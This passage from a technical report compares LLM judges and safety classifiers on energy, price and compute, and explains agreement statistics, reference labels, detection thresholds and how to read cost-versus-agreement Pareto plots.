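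Lower numerical precision doesn't reliably save energy either. In all seven of Chung and colleagues' comparisons at batch sizes of 8 to 16, 8-bit models used 13% to 56% more energy than their 16-bit versions, partly because converting between formats takes extra operations. At batch sizes of 65 to 256, the 8-bit models used less energy in 11 of 12 comparisons. Counting an 8-bit operation as half of a 16-bit one, as DeepSeek does, would wrongly rank the 8-bit version of an evaluator as using less energy when it serves only a few requests at a time.

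FLOPs predict energy use best when the evaluator has a long input and a short output. Fernandez and colleagues estimated the energy a dense model would need if an A6000 always ran at its rated speed and power, then compared this with energy use based on measurements. With vLLM, the model used 64% more energy than estimated on two sets of chat requests and 27% more on code-completion requests. The code requests averaged about 2,500 input tokens and 23 output tokens, similar to a judge giving a short verdict on a long transcript. With unoptimised software, energy use was two to six times the estimate.

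### Running time on a laptop and an edge device

A developer might want to run a small evaluator on a user's own device, for example to screen private messages. In *Does Mixture-of-Experts Actually Help Inference on Consumer and Edge Hardware?*, Alfarizy, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) compared OLMoE with three dense models on a MacBook Pro with an M2 Pro chip and on a Jetson Orin Nano, a small Nvidia board with 8 GB of memory. They compressed the models to about 4 bits per weight and ran each one 45 times on each device, generating up to 256 tokens per run. They measured energy only on the Jetson because they considered Apple's power readings too unreliable.

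| Model | Active / total parameters | Tokens per second, M2 Pro | Tokens per second, Jetson | Joules per written token, Jetson | Peak memory, Jetson |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1.0B / 1.0B | 127.4 | 33.4 | 0.45 | 1.9 GiB |
| OLMoE | 1.3B / 6.9B | 114.5 | 22.9 | 0.96 | 8.0 GiB |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.5B / 1.5B | 88.0 | 24.6 | 0.56 | 2.1 GiB |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2.0B / 2.0B | 59.9 | 15.4 | 0.93 | 3.4 GiB |

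On the laptop, active parameter count correctly predicted the speed order of all four models. On the Jetson, OLMoE was slightly slower than Qwen2.5-1.5B and used about as much energy per token as Gemma-2-2B, which has 50% more active parameters than OLMoE.

In measurements by Alfarizy and colleagues, OLMoE matched the speed and energy use of a dense model with between 1.5 and 2 billion parameters, which is much closer to its active count of 1.3 billion than to its total of 6.9 billion. If speed depended on total parameters, OLMoE would have been more than three times slower than Gemma-2-2B, but it was about 50% faster. Alfarizy and colleagues conclude that on edge hardware with limited memory bandwidth, cost tracks total parameters and not active ones. Their memory figures support this conclusion, but their speed and energy figures don't.

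The researchers attribute the Jetson results mainly to fetching expert weights from memory. They ruled out the router's arithmetic, which took under 9% of the time spent in the MoE layers. But a single request reads only the experts it uses, so the full set of weights shouldn't slow down each token when there is enough memory. OLMoE filled the Jetson's memory, and the operating system had to compress some of the data to make room. This may have caused part of the slowdown, in which case the same model would run faster on a board with more memory.

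### Price

Studies that include closed models usually use price instead of active parameters, because the developers don't disclose parameter counts. Feng, Zhou and colleagues (2026) chose the judges for *DocScope*, a benchmark for answering questions about long documents, by comparing agreement with human labels against the price per question on OpenRouter, a marketplace for model APIs. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance.

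In tests by Feng and colleagues, GPT-5.5 reached a kappa of 0.933 for checking final answers at 0.38 cents per question, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash reached 0.920 at 0.005 cents. GPT-5.5 cost 70 times as much, but the difference in accuracy was about one of the 150 verdicts tested. For judging whether a model had pointed to the right region of a page, GPT-5.5 scored 0.821 and Qwen3.6-Plus scored 0.791 at a fifteenth of the price. They chose GPT-5.5 for that task and Qwen3.6-Plus for checking answers, where it had the highest kappa.

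These prices are what a user would have paid, but they don't measure the judges' computation. An API price includes the provider's profit margin and the cost of machines that sit idle when demand is low. It also depends on how many requests the provider can batch, discounts for cached prompts, and promotions. A 70-fold difference in price could therefore correspond to a much smaller difference in FLOPs.

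#### Searching for judges by price and agreement

Researchers who run open models themselves can exclude the provider's margin from their cost estimates by using the rental price of a GPU. *Tuning LLM Judge Design Decisions for 1/1000 of the Cost* (Salinas, Swelam and Hutter, 2025) does this in its search for accurate, cheap judges. It combines seven open models with 80 prompts, four temperatures (settings for how random the output is), and a choice between judging each pair of answers in one order or both, for a total of 4,480 possible judges.

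The search tested all of the judges on 400 human-labelled comparisons, then the best 1,200 judges on 1,200 comparisons, and then the best 400 on 3,548. Each stage favoured judges that no other judge beat on both cost and agreement with the human labels. The search cost about $2,100. Earlier benchmarks tested judges by how well each one ranks a set of chat models, and testing the same number of judges that way would have cost about $2.2 million.

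The next table gives results on 3,000 new comparisons. Choosing at random matches the human label 33% of the time, and always choosing the longer answer matches it 42% of the time.

| Judge | Parameters | Agreement with humans | Cost per 1,000 annotations |
|---|---|---|---|
| PandaLM | 7B | 38% | $6.00 |
| JudgeLM | 7B | 42% | $8.60 |
| Tuned, small | under 10B | 45% | $0.21 |
| Tuned, medium | up to 32B | 47% | $0.48 |
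| Tuned, large | up to 72B | 49% | $0.48 |
| Arena-Hard prompt with GPT-4o mini | undisclosed | 50% | $1.20 |

PandaLM and JudgeLM are among the smallest judges in the table but cost the most. At the rate Salinas and colleagues calculated for Qwen2.5 7B, $6 would pay for 50 million tokens, or 50,000 per annotation. PandaLM can't have needed that many, so slow serving probably explains most of its cost.

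Their rental-based rates also vary between dense models in ways parameter counts don't predict. Llama 3.1 70B cost $0.35 per million tokens, 3.2 times as much as Llama 3.1 8B at $0.11, though it has nearly nine times as many parameters. (The paper's table lists these prices as per thousand tokens, which doesn't fit its other figures.) Qwen2.5 32B cost $0.36, slightly more than the 70-billion-parameter Llama. The researchers ran the 70-billion-parameter model on an H100 at $2.79 an hour and the smaller ones on L40 GPUs at $0.99 an hour, so these ratios partly reflect the choice of GPU.

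Within a single model, the prompt strongly affected both cost and agreement. Asking the judge to first write an explanation or its own answer added tokens and tended to reduce agreement.

#### Prices for relevance labels

*LLMs can be Fooled into Labelling a Document as Relevant* (Alaofi, Scholer and colleagues, 2024) plots Cohen's kappa against the cost of 10,000 labels for nine models, each with three prompts. The models judged how relevant passages were to search queries, and kappa measured their agreement with human assessors on 4,222 passages. Agreement rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of cost, so each further gain in kappa required multiplying the budget.

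This trend had large exceptions. With the shortest prompt, labelling all the passages cost $2.63 with the open LLaMA 3 70B and $29.49 with GPT-4, yet the two had similar kappas. GPT-4o agreed with the assessors substantially more often than GPT-4 did, at less than half the cost. A prompt that asked for an explanation usually cost more, because of the extra output, and didn't always improve agreement.

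The prices date from May and June 2024. The researchers paid Microsoft's cloud service for the GPT models and Amazon's for the others, so the 11-fold price gap between GPT-4 and LLaMA reflects differences in pricing policy as well as computation.

#### When the smaller model costs 600 times more

Price and active parameters diverge most in *LLMs for automatic annotation of Mandarin narrative transcripts* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026). The task was to mark which of 17 story elements, such as a character's goal or the outcome of an attempt, appeared in 64 spoken stories. The researchers used three models through APIs and ran a fourth, a dense 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, on a rented GPU.

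| Model | Tokens | Cost | Time | Kappa with human annotators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (API) | 112,575 | ¥0.08 | 10 minutes | 0.751 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (API) | 320,393 | ¥0.66 | 30 minutes | 0.794 |
| Qwen3-max-preview (API) | 131,065 | free trial | 10 minutes | 0.725 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B (rented GPU) | 635,726 | ¥50.61 | 38 hours | 0.530 |

DeepSeek-V3 has 37 billion active parameters, more than two and a half times as many as the 14B model, but the 14B model cost about 630 times as much to run. The formula for cost ratios from earlier in this report separates the causes:

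630 ≈ (14 / 37) × (635,726 / 112,575) × 300

The first factor, the ratio of active parameters, favours the 14B model. The second, the ratio of tokens, more than cancels that advantage because the 14B model reasons at length. Together they imply that the 14B model did about twice as much arithmetic as DeepSeek-V3. The remaining factor of 300 is the difference in price per FLOP.

Most of that factor probably comes from poor use of the rented GPU. It processed fewer than five tokens per second, and Zhao and colleagues paid for the whole GPU by the hour. DeepSeek can batch requests from many customers, so each one pays for a small share of the machine. At the rates Salinas and colleagues calculated for dense models of 7 and 32 billion parameters, the 14B model's tokens would have cost between $0.08 and $0.23, or roughly ¥0.5 to ¥1.6. A judge that writes long outputs would cost somewhat more,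 but the bill could plausibly have been a tenth of what Zhao and colleagues paid. DeepSeek-V3 would still have been cheaper, and it agreed with the annotators much more often.

The API prices are also hard to interpret. Qwen3-max-preview used computation but was free during a trial period, and a price of zero can't be plotted on a logarithmic axis. DeepSeek-R1 cost eight times as much as DeepSeek-V3, although it has the same active parameter count and processed only 2.8 times as many tokens.

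For this project, the choice between the API models hardly affected the budget. Labelling all 414 stories with DeepSeek-R1 cost less than ¥5, while people spent about 21 hours checking the results. If a model with a kappa a few points higher reduced that checking, the savings could easily exceed the entire API bill.

### Which measure answers which question

| Question | Most useful measure | Details to report with it |
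|---|---|---|
| Can other researchers reproduce the comparison? | Active parameters and compute per judgment | Which weights count as active, tokens read and written, number of samples |
| What hardware will the evaluator need? | Total parameters and cache size for memory; measured speed for the number of machines | GPU, precision, batch size, software version |
| What will it cost to run? | Price per judgment, or GPU hours multiplied by the rental rate | Date, provider, caching, discounts, how busy the GPU was |
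| How much energy will it use? | Measured joules per judgment | GPU, batch size, software, which components the measurement covers |

Hardware planning requires measurements on the intended machine, since OLMoE compared differently with Qwen2.5-1.5B on a laptop than on a Jetson. Energy measurements usually cover only the GPU. Chung and colleagues attribute 50–70% of a data centre's power use to GPUs and similar chips, so the total energy used for a judgment may be 1.4 to 2 times the measured figure.

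## What agreement measures

Plots that compare evaluators usually show agreement as one number per model. That number also depends on the statistic, the reference labels, the task, and the threshold at which the evaluator flags an item. Changing any of these can change the models' ranking.

### Agreement statistics

Percent agreement is the share of items on which the evaluator's verdict matches the reference. It can be misleading because two raters who label at random also agree on some items, and on most of them if the same label makes up nearly all of each rater's answers.

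Cohen's kappa, which Han, Titericz and colleagues (2025), in *Judge's Verdict*, use to compare 54 models as judges, corrects for this:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Here Pₒ is the observed agreement and Pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. For yes/no labels, if the evaluator answers "yes" on a fraction p of items and the reference answers "yes" on a fraction q, then Pₑ = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q). Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

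Scott's pi has the same form, but calculates chance agreement as if both raters answered "yes" at their average rate, m = (p + q)/2, so that Pₑ = m² + (1 − m)². Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, prefer pi because kappa can be too high for a judge whose rate of "yes" verdicts is far from the reference's. Suppose a lenient judge grades 50 right and 50 wrong answers, and accepts all the right ones and 40 of the wrong ones. It agrees with the reference on 60% of the items, as does a second judge that accepts only 50 answers. Kappa is 0.20 for both judges, but pi is 0.05 for the lenient judge and 0.20 for the other.

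Researchers often use F1 when one class matters more, such as harmful content:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

TP is the number of harmful items the evaluator flags, FP the number of safe items it flags, and FN the number of harmful items it misses. Safe items that it passes don't appear in the formula.

#### Unbalanced labels

In a hypothetical test, human annotators have labelled 10 of 100 responses as harmful. Two judges each make ten mistakes.

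| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful responses flagged (of 10) | 2 | 8 |
| Safe responses flagged (of 90) | 2 | 8 |
| Percent agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 86.8% | 77.2% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.24 | 0.56 |
| Scott's pi | 0.23 | 0.56 |
| F1 | 29% | 62% |

Judge A misses most of the harmful responses, but its percent agreement is as high as Judge B's because it passes nearly everything and 90% of the responses are safe. A judge that passed every response would also reach 90% agreement, but its kappa would be zero.

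Kappa also changes with the balance of labels. If Judge B kept the same error rates on a test set where half the items were harmful, its percent agreement would fall from 90% to 86%, and its kappa would rise from 0.56 to 0.71. Kappas from different test sets are therefore hard to compare.

Kappa can also be very low when almost all the labels are the same, even if the raters usually agree. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a study of extracting legal reasoning from court decisions, reports a kappa of −0.11 on one rating scale, although 78.6% of the ratings matched exactly and none differed by more than a point. Because of this problem, *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports percent agreement as well as chance-corrected figures.

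Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, argue that neither F1 nor kappa suits a judge whose job is to compare how often different models misbehave. If the judge flags a share TPR of the violations and a share FPR of the acceptable responses, a true difference of Δx between two models' violation rates appears as

Δy = (TPR − FPR) × Δx

The factor TPR − FPR is called Youden's J, and balanced accuracy is (J + 1)/2. In one of their examples, 8.3% of 1,000 responses are violations. The first judge catches 76% of them and wrongly flags 15% of the other responses, while the second catches 57% and wrongly flags 8%. The second judge scores higher on percent agreement, F1 and kappa (0.42 against 0.38, calculated from their counts). But J is 0.61 for the first judge and 0.49 for the second, so a true 10-point difference in violation rate between two models would appear as 6.1 points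 with the first judge and 4.9 with the second. A team that reviews every flagged item might still choose the second judge, because it flags 69 acceptable responses instead of 133.

#### Scores and pairs

For evaluators that give scores, researchers often report a correlation. Pearson correlation measures how closely the evaluator's scores and the reference scores follow a straight line. Rank correlation uses only the order of the scores. Kendall's tau, for example, is the share of item pairs that the two raters rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. Spearman's coefficient is the Pearson correlation of the ranks.

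Correlation doesn't require the scores to match. A judge that marks every response one point lower than a human has a correlation of 1 with the human but never gives the same score. Han and colleagues therefore used correlation only as a filter. Of their 54 judges, 36 had a correlation of at least 0.80 with the average human score, and 27 of those also had a kappa close to or above the level of agreement between humans.

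In pairwise comparison, judges often change their choice when the two responses swap places. *LLMAdBench* (2026), which tests judges on chatbot responses that contain advertising, ran eight judges on each pair in both orders. On average, their verdicts were inconsistent in 31% of comparisons, and even the most stable judge was inconsistent in 24%.

*On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (2025) uses order-consistent accuracy, which counts only the pairs that a judge gets right in both orders. FARE-20B's JudgeBench scores use the same measure. The benchmark's original paper, *JudgeBench* (2024), is slightly more lenient and also accepts a correct choice in one order with a tie in the other. Order-consistent accuracy isn't comparable with ordinary accuracy, because a judge that is right 80% of the time in each order can score anywhere from 60% to 80%, depending on whether it makes its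 mistakes on the same pairs.

### The choice of reference

"Agreement with humans" can mean very different things for the same judge. In *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, Narayanan (2026) used SummEval, a set of 1,600 machine-written summaries of news articles. Three experts and five crowdworkers had rated every summary from 1 to 5 on coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. Narayanan ran six dense Qwen2.5 models as judges and correlated each model's scores with each panel's average ratings. The table gives Pearson correlations averaged over the four qualities.

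| Judge | Correlation with three experts | Correlation with five crowdworkers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 0.133 | 0.031 |
| 1.5B | 0.405 | 0.019 |
| 3B | 0.321 | 0.052 |
| 7B | 0.484 | 0.053 |
| 14B | 0.489 | 0.035 |
| 32B | 0.550 | 0.039 |
| One member of the panel, against the others | 0.761 | 0.622 |

A plot of these models would show agreement with the experts rising steeply as parameter count increases, while agreement with the crowdworkers would stay flat and close to zero.

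Each crowdworker agreed fairly well with the rest of the panel, so they weren't rating at random. But they seem to have responded to something different from what the experts did, because their ratings varied with the news article and hardly at all with which of the 16 systems had written the summary, while the experts' ratings distinguished between systems. The experts' average predicted the crowdworkers' ratings no better than the 32B judge did. Correcting for noise in the ratings wouldn't reveal the problem, because both panels' averages are reliable.

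SummEval is only one dataset, and the panels differed in procedure as well as expertise. The experts rated in two rounds and could see each other's first-round scores before the second, which probably raised their agreement with each other. The result shows that an agreement figure is hard to interpret without knowing who supplied the labels, but it doesn't show which panel was right.

#### Agreement between humans

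Researchers often compare a judge's agreement with human annotators to the annotators' agreement with each other. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a benchmark of undesirable behaviour in AI systems, the judge agreed with human annotators on 86.7% of labels, with a kappa of 0.71. The annotators agreed with each other on 88.9%, with a kappa of 0.76. The human figure comes from only 90 comparisons, so the gap of about two points is equal to two labels.

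In *Judge's Verdict*, five judges had a higher kappa than the average of 0.801 between pairs of human experts, and the best reached 0.813. Model size made little difference near this level. Qwen3-30B-A3B, with about 3 billion active parameters, reached 0.780, and the dense Llama 3.1 405B reached 0.790.

A judge can agree with a human rater more closely than two human raters agree with each other, because both people in a pair make errors. Suppose each rater's score is a shared opinion plus an independent personal error, and two raters correlate at R. A judge that reproduced the shared opinion exactly would correlate with either rater at √R, which is higher than R. For the SummEval experts' coherence ratings, Narayanan estimates R at 0.559, so a perfect judge could reach 0.75 against one expert and 0.89 against the average of all three, because averaging partly cancels their errors.

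A judge can match the average of several raters more easily than it can match one rater. Comparing a judge's correlation with that average to the correlation between individual raters can therefore make the judge look better than a human. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) tested five judges on answers in eight Indian languages. The raters had a correlation of 0.474 with each other on whether an answer met the task's checkable requirements. The judges' average correlation with individual raters, the like-for-like comparison, was lower, at 0.418. Their average correlation with the mean of three raters was higher, at 0.519.

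#### References made by models

Many tests take their reference labels from other models, which are much cheaper than human annotators. High agreement with these labels is weaker evidence of quality than high agreement with human labels, because models can share mistakes. When Mukherjee and colleagues had model judges rate how natural the language was, the judges correlated with each other about as strongly as humans did (0.356 and 0.357), but they correlated with the humans at 0.207. How2Judge also agreed more often with GPT-5, its teacher model, than with people.

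The response labels used to test Iris Content Guard, the single-pass safety classifier, are of this kind, since each is the majority vote of three language models. Ovalle and colleagues did compare model-made labels with human ones, and found that a jury of models matched the majority of three annotators on 88% of requests and 83% of responses. But that jury labelled Iris's training data, and a separate panel of models labelled the test responses.

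Iris was trained using one group of models, and another group labelled the test responses, so any errors the two groups share would raise its score. The request labels come from sorting the test prompts into four levels, from clearly harmless to clearly harmful. Iris leads the next best model by 0.3 points of F1 on requests and 7.7 points on responses. Shared errors could explain the larger lead on responses, but Iris may also be better at judging them.

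### What the evaluator receives

Giving an evaluator the correct answer can matter more than using a much larger model. Chandak and colleagues compared two ways of grading free-form answers. A judge received the question and a model's answer and decided whether the answer was correct. A matcher also received a reference answer and decided whether the two answers meant the same thing.

MATH is a mathematics benchmark where software can check the answers by rule. On difficult MATH questions, Qwen3 1.7B, used as a matcher without reasoning, had a Scott's pi of 0.97 against the rule-based grades. DeepSeek-V3, which has about 22 times as many active parameters, reached 0.98 as a matcher but only 0.72 as a judge. The small dense model with a reference answer therefore agreed with the rule-based grades far more closely than the larger model did without one.

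To test free-form answers, the researchers took questions from MMLU-Pro, which covers many academic subjects, and GPQA-Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions. They removed the answer options and collected about 800 answers on each benchmark from four models. Two of them independently graded the answers against the references, using web searches and calculators. They kept only the 493 MMLU-Pro questions and 126 GPQA-Diamond questions that both graders considered specific enough to have a single correct answer.

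On both benchmarks, Qwen3 4B came close to human-level grading as a matcher, and larger DeepSeek and Llama models were within the range of agreement between the two graders. Every judge without a reference did worse. More than 80% of the errors that DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's o4-mini made as judges came from accepting wrong answers. Without the reference, a judge almost has to solve the problem itself, while a matcher often only has to recognise a paraphrase or convert a unit.

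The human graders also worked from the reference answers, so a mistake in a reference would cause the same error in their grades and the matcher's. The method doesn't extend to summaries, translations or proofs, which have many acceptable answers. Chandak and colleagues also didn't test the matcher on answers made deliberately vague so that it would accept them. Within those limits, the result is a strong reason to plot evaluators with references separately from those without, because a combined plot would make active parameter count seem to matter less than it does.

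### Ranking responses to one prompt

A correlation calculated over a whole dataset can overstate how well a judge picks the best of several responses to the same prompt. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 score four responses to each of 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. Landesberg checked these scores against a quality score supplied with the dataset.

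Across all responses, GPT-5's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores. Much of this correlation came from differences between prompts, since some prompts got better responses than others from every model. Landesberg removed that effect by subtracting each prompt's average from both sets of scores, and the correlation fell to 0.27.

The response GPT-5 scored highest was the best one 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% for a random choice. Choosing by GPT-5's scores achieved only 21% of the improvement over random choice that perfect selection would bring.

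Ties were part of the problem. GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores and gave equal scores to 67% of the pairs of responses to the same prompt. Suppose four responses have true qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. If the judge gives all four the same score, the choice among them is random and the chosen response has an expected quality of 0.74.

When GPT-5 compared two responses directly, ties fell from 60% to 4%, and its share of the possible improvement rose from 21% to 61%. In a stricter test with four responses per prompt, however, comparing every pair did worse than scoring each response.

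The mix of responses also affects the correlation. Adding a deliberately bad response to each prompt raised GPT-5's overall correlation from 0.47 to 0.82, although it was no better at separating the similar responses.

In a smaller test of five judges, all had higher correlations overall than within prompts. Claude Sonnet 4 had a higher overall correlation than GPT-4.1 mini (0.59 against 0.56) but a lower one within prompts (0.42 against 0.47). Sonnet still achieved slightly more of the possible improvement (48% against 44%), so within-prompt correlation doesn't perfectly predict improvement either. Landesberg considers overall correlation suitable when the judge's task is to compare the average quality of models.

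### The choice of threshold

An evaluator that produces a score needs a threshold above which it flags an item. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful items but also flags more safe ones. Researchers can compare evaluators fairly by fixing the false-positive rate, the share of safe items flagged. For each evaluator, they find the lowest threshold that flags no more than, say, 5% of safe items, and report the share of harmful items the evaluator catches at that threshold.

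Ovalle and colleagues report both this measure and F1. For models that write a verdict, they derived a score from the probabilities of the verdict tokens. The table gives their results for responses, with the reasoning models at their highest effort. The share of harmful responses caught by default is calculated from the paper's other figures.

| Evaluator | F1, default | Harmful caught, default | Safe flagged, default | Harmful caught, 5% limit | Harmful caught, 10% limit |
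|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris Content Guard | 89.0% | 95% | 5.8% | 93.2% | 97.5% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 81.3% | 92% | 11.0% | 48.3% | 87.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 80.3% | 94% | 12.8% | 31.0% | 78.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 78.6% | 90% | 12.2% | 39.5% | 76.2% |
| Shieldstral | 71.0% | 63% | 4.5% | 65.7% | 76.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 67.9% | 68% | 10.1% | 35.4% | 67.4% |

GLM-5.3-Flash has the second-highest F1, ten points above Shieldstral's, but at the 5% limit it catches 48.3% of harmful responses while Shieldstral catches 65.7%. At the 10% limit, GLM is ahead again.

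By default, GLM flags 364 of the 3,298 safe responses, but the 5% limit allows only 164. Raising the threshold enough to remove the 200 extra flags also loses about 460 of the 962 harmful responses GLM had caught. Reasoning models' scores cluster near 0 and 1, so many correct and incorrect flags have almost the same score and no threshold separates them well. Ovalle and colleagues trained Iris to produce graded scores, which gives it an advantage on this measure.

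Reasoning seems to cause some of the clustering. In *Reasoning's Razor* (2025), a reasoning model caught 76.9% of unsafe content by default, while flagging 15.3% of safe content. With false positives held to 1%, it caught 13.8%. When the model wrongly flagged an item, its confidence had usually risen to near certainty during the reasoning. In the Iris comparison, the effect of more reasoning varied by model. At the 5% limit, Qwen3.8-27B caught 57.2% of harmful responses at low effort and 39.5% at its highest. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash also did better at low effort, but GLM and both gpt-oss-safeguard models did better at high effort.

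Unlike detection at a fixed false-positive rate, F1 also depends on how common harmful content is. In this test, 24% of the responses are harmful, but in ordinary traffic the share might be only 1%. If each model kept the same error rates at its default threshold, GLM's F1 would then fall from 81% to 14% because most of its flags would be false alarms. Shieldstral's would fall from 71% to 21%, putting it ahead of GLM.

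## Reading a plot of compute against agreement

Papers that compare evaluators often put cost on the horizontal axis and agreement on the vertical axis, so evaluators with low cost and high agreement appear towards the upper left. *Economic Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) describes a similar plot, with error rate in place of agreement, as the typical way to judge language models on several goals at once.

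The comparison of Iris Content Guard with seven other models is a good worked example because Ovalle and colleagues give an active parameter count and a compute figure for every model. The vertical measure is the share of 1,479 harmful requests that each evaluator catches while flagging at most 5% of safe requests. The compute figures assume that models with a policy prompt reuse it across items. The last two columns, calculated from the paper's figures, mark the frontier without Iris.

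| Evaluator (reasoning effort) | Active parameters | TFLOP per item | Harmful requests caught | Frontier by active parameters | Frontier by TFLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris Content Guard | 3.2B | 9.8 | 78.6% | – | – |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b (low) | 3.6B | 14.6 | 40.6% | no | yes |
| Shieldstral | 3.43B | 19.9 | 40.4% | yes | no |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b (low) | 5.1B | 21.5 | 40.3% | no | no |
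| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B | 7.57B | 27.4 | 45.2% | no | yes |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b (high) | 3.6B | 29.9 | 66.1% | yes | yes |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b (high) | 5.1B | 31.5 | 62.3% | no | no |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash (50) | 8B in, 16B out | 42.3 | 55.1% | no | no |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash (100) | 8B in, 16B out | 52.5 | 46.6% | no | no |
| GLM-5.3-Flash (low) | 18B | 64.2 | 41.2% | no | no |
| GLM-5.3-Flash (max) | 18B | 98.4 | 51.2% | no | no |
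| Qwen3.8-27B (low) | 25.6B | 127.5 | 70.6% | yes | yes |
| Qwen3.8-27B (xhigh) | 25.6B | 140.3 | 66.1% | no | no |

### Points, gaps and curves

Each point is one model at one setting, so these eight models make 13 points on a plot of compute. On a plot of active parameters, the points for a model's two settings have the same horizontal position, and authors often show only one of them.

The compute axis is usually logarithmic, so equal distances represent equal ratios. Moving from 15 to 30 TFLOP covers the same distance as moving from 65 to 130. A logarithmic axis spreads the seven lowest-compute points in the table over more than two fifths of the plot, whereas a linear axis would crowd them into the left-hand sixth. However, the logarithmic axis makes large absolute differences look small towards the right, and a team running millions of judgments pays for the absolute difference.

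One evaluator dominates another if it uses no more compute, has at least as high agreement, and is better on at least one of the two. At high effort, gpt-oss-safeguard-20b dominates gpt-oss-safeguard-120b because it uses less compute (29.9 TFLOP against 31.5) and catches more harmful requests (66.1% against 62.3%). If one evaluator uses less compute but the other has higher agreement, neither dominates.

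The Pareto frontier consists of the points that no other point dominates. *Reinforcement Inference* (2026), which studies when a model should answer a question a second time, gives a simple way to find it. The method sorts the points from least to most compute, then keeps each point that is more accurate than all the points before it.

Ovalle and colleagues use the idea loosely in one place. They call Iris "a clear Pareto improvement" on public benchmarks that they filtered to match their own policy, while noting that the best reasoning model scores slightly higher. On requests, GLM-5.3-Flash has a mean F1 of 94.2% and Iris 94.1%. Iris uses far less compute, but it doesn't dominate GLM, so both belong on the frontier.

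When two points are at the same height, the horizontal gap between them shows how much less compute one evaluator uses for the same agreement. At their highest settings, gpt-oss-safeguard-20b and Qwen3.8-27B catch 977 and 978 of the 1,479 harmful requests. Qwen3.8-27B has 7.1 times as many active parameters but uses only 4.7 times as much compute, so the saving looks larger if the horizontal axis shows active parameters instead of compute.

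The vertical gap between two evaluators that use the same compute is the difference in their agreement. Shieldstral and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b have almost the same number of active parameters, so a plot by active parameters makes them look nearly equal in compute, with gpt-oss-safeguard-20b at high effort almost 26 points higher in agreement. In fact, gpt-oss-safeguard-20b uses 50% more compute per item to reach that score.

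Some plots join one model's effort settings with a line. For gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, the line rises steeply, from 40.6% at 14.6 TFLOP to 66.1% at 29.9 TFLOP. For Qwen3.8-27B and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash it falls, because the higher setting uses more compute and catches fewer harmful requests at the 5% limit. With active parameters on the horizontal axis, these lines would be vertical, and a reader couldn't tell which end used more compute. Even on a compute axis, the lines need some caution, because each connects only two measured settings, and the low- and high-effort runs of the gpt-oss models also used different serving software.

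### Two cost axes, two frontiers

On this test, Iris has the fewest active parameters, uses the least compute and detects more harmful requests than any other evaluator. It therefore dominates the others whether the plot uses active parameter count or compute.

It does affect the comparison of the other seven. A team might be unable to use Iris because the team needs to change the policy without retraining, or works in a language other than English. If the plot uses active parameters and each model's best setting, the frontier without Iris consists of Shieldstral, gpt-oss-safeguard-20b and Qwen3.8-27B. This is true whether the plot uses the input or the output count for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. If the plot uses compute and every setting, the frontier has four points: gpt-oss-safeguard-20b at low effort, Qwen3Guard, gpt-oss-safeguard-20b at high effort, and Qwen3.8-27B at low effort.

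Shieldstral drops out because its low active parameter count does not mean low compute use. It has 5% fewer active parameters than gpt-oss-safeguard-20b but uses 36% more compute per item than that model does at low effort. It would have kept its place if it had caught more harmful requests than that model, but its catch rate was 0.2 percentage points lower, a difference of two or three requests out of 1,479.

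The low-effort and high-effort settings of gpt-oss-safeguard-20b have the same number of active parameters, and high effort catches far more, so low effort looks pointless when evaluators are compared by active parameters. Low effort becomes worth considering when they are compared by compute, because it uses less than high effort and the least of the remaining options.

Qwen3Guard is on the frontier because it generates so few tokens. Despite its larger active parameter count, it uses 8% less compute than gpt-oss-safeguard-20b does at high effort. The evidence for placing it there is weak, because the compute figures are lower bounds that omit retries, and a slightly higher figure for Qwen3Guard could reverse the order.

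An evaluator on the frontier can still be a poor choice. For 9% more compute than Qwen3Guard, a team could catch 66.1% of harmful requests instead of 45.2%. For the same compute as Qwen3Guard, it could catch about 62% by sending a random 84% of requests to gpt-oss-safeguard-20b at high effort and the rest to the same model at low effort. On a plot with a linear compute axis, if a point lies below the straight line between two others, a mixture of those two will do better for the same compute.

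*PoQ-Judge* (2026), another example, presents three small judges as a clear frontier between quality and speed. The middle one, MiniLM, takes 13 milliseconds per judgment and has a correlation of 0.676 with the reference scores, compared with 0.747 for the most accurate judge, DeBERTa. The paper reports that its fastest judge takes under a millisecond and is 15 times faster than DeBERTa, so DeBERTa must take less than 15 milliseconds. Choosing MiniLM over DeBERTa therefore saves less than 2 milliseconds per judgment and lowers the correlation by 0.07.

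Changing the cost axis has also changed the frontier in other fields. Dehghani and colleagues compared image classifiers and found that the EfficientNet family was on the frontier when they measured cost in parameters or FLOPs, but the Swin Transformer family dominated when they used measured speed. They recommend plotting results against every available cost measure. They observe that the measures are mostly consistent within a single model family, so this precaution matters less for a plot of differently sized dense models from one developer than for a plot like the one above.

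### Sampling error

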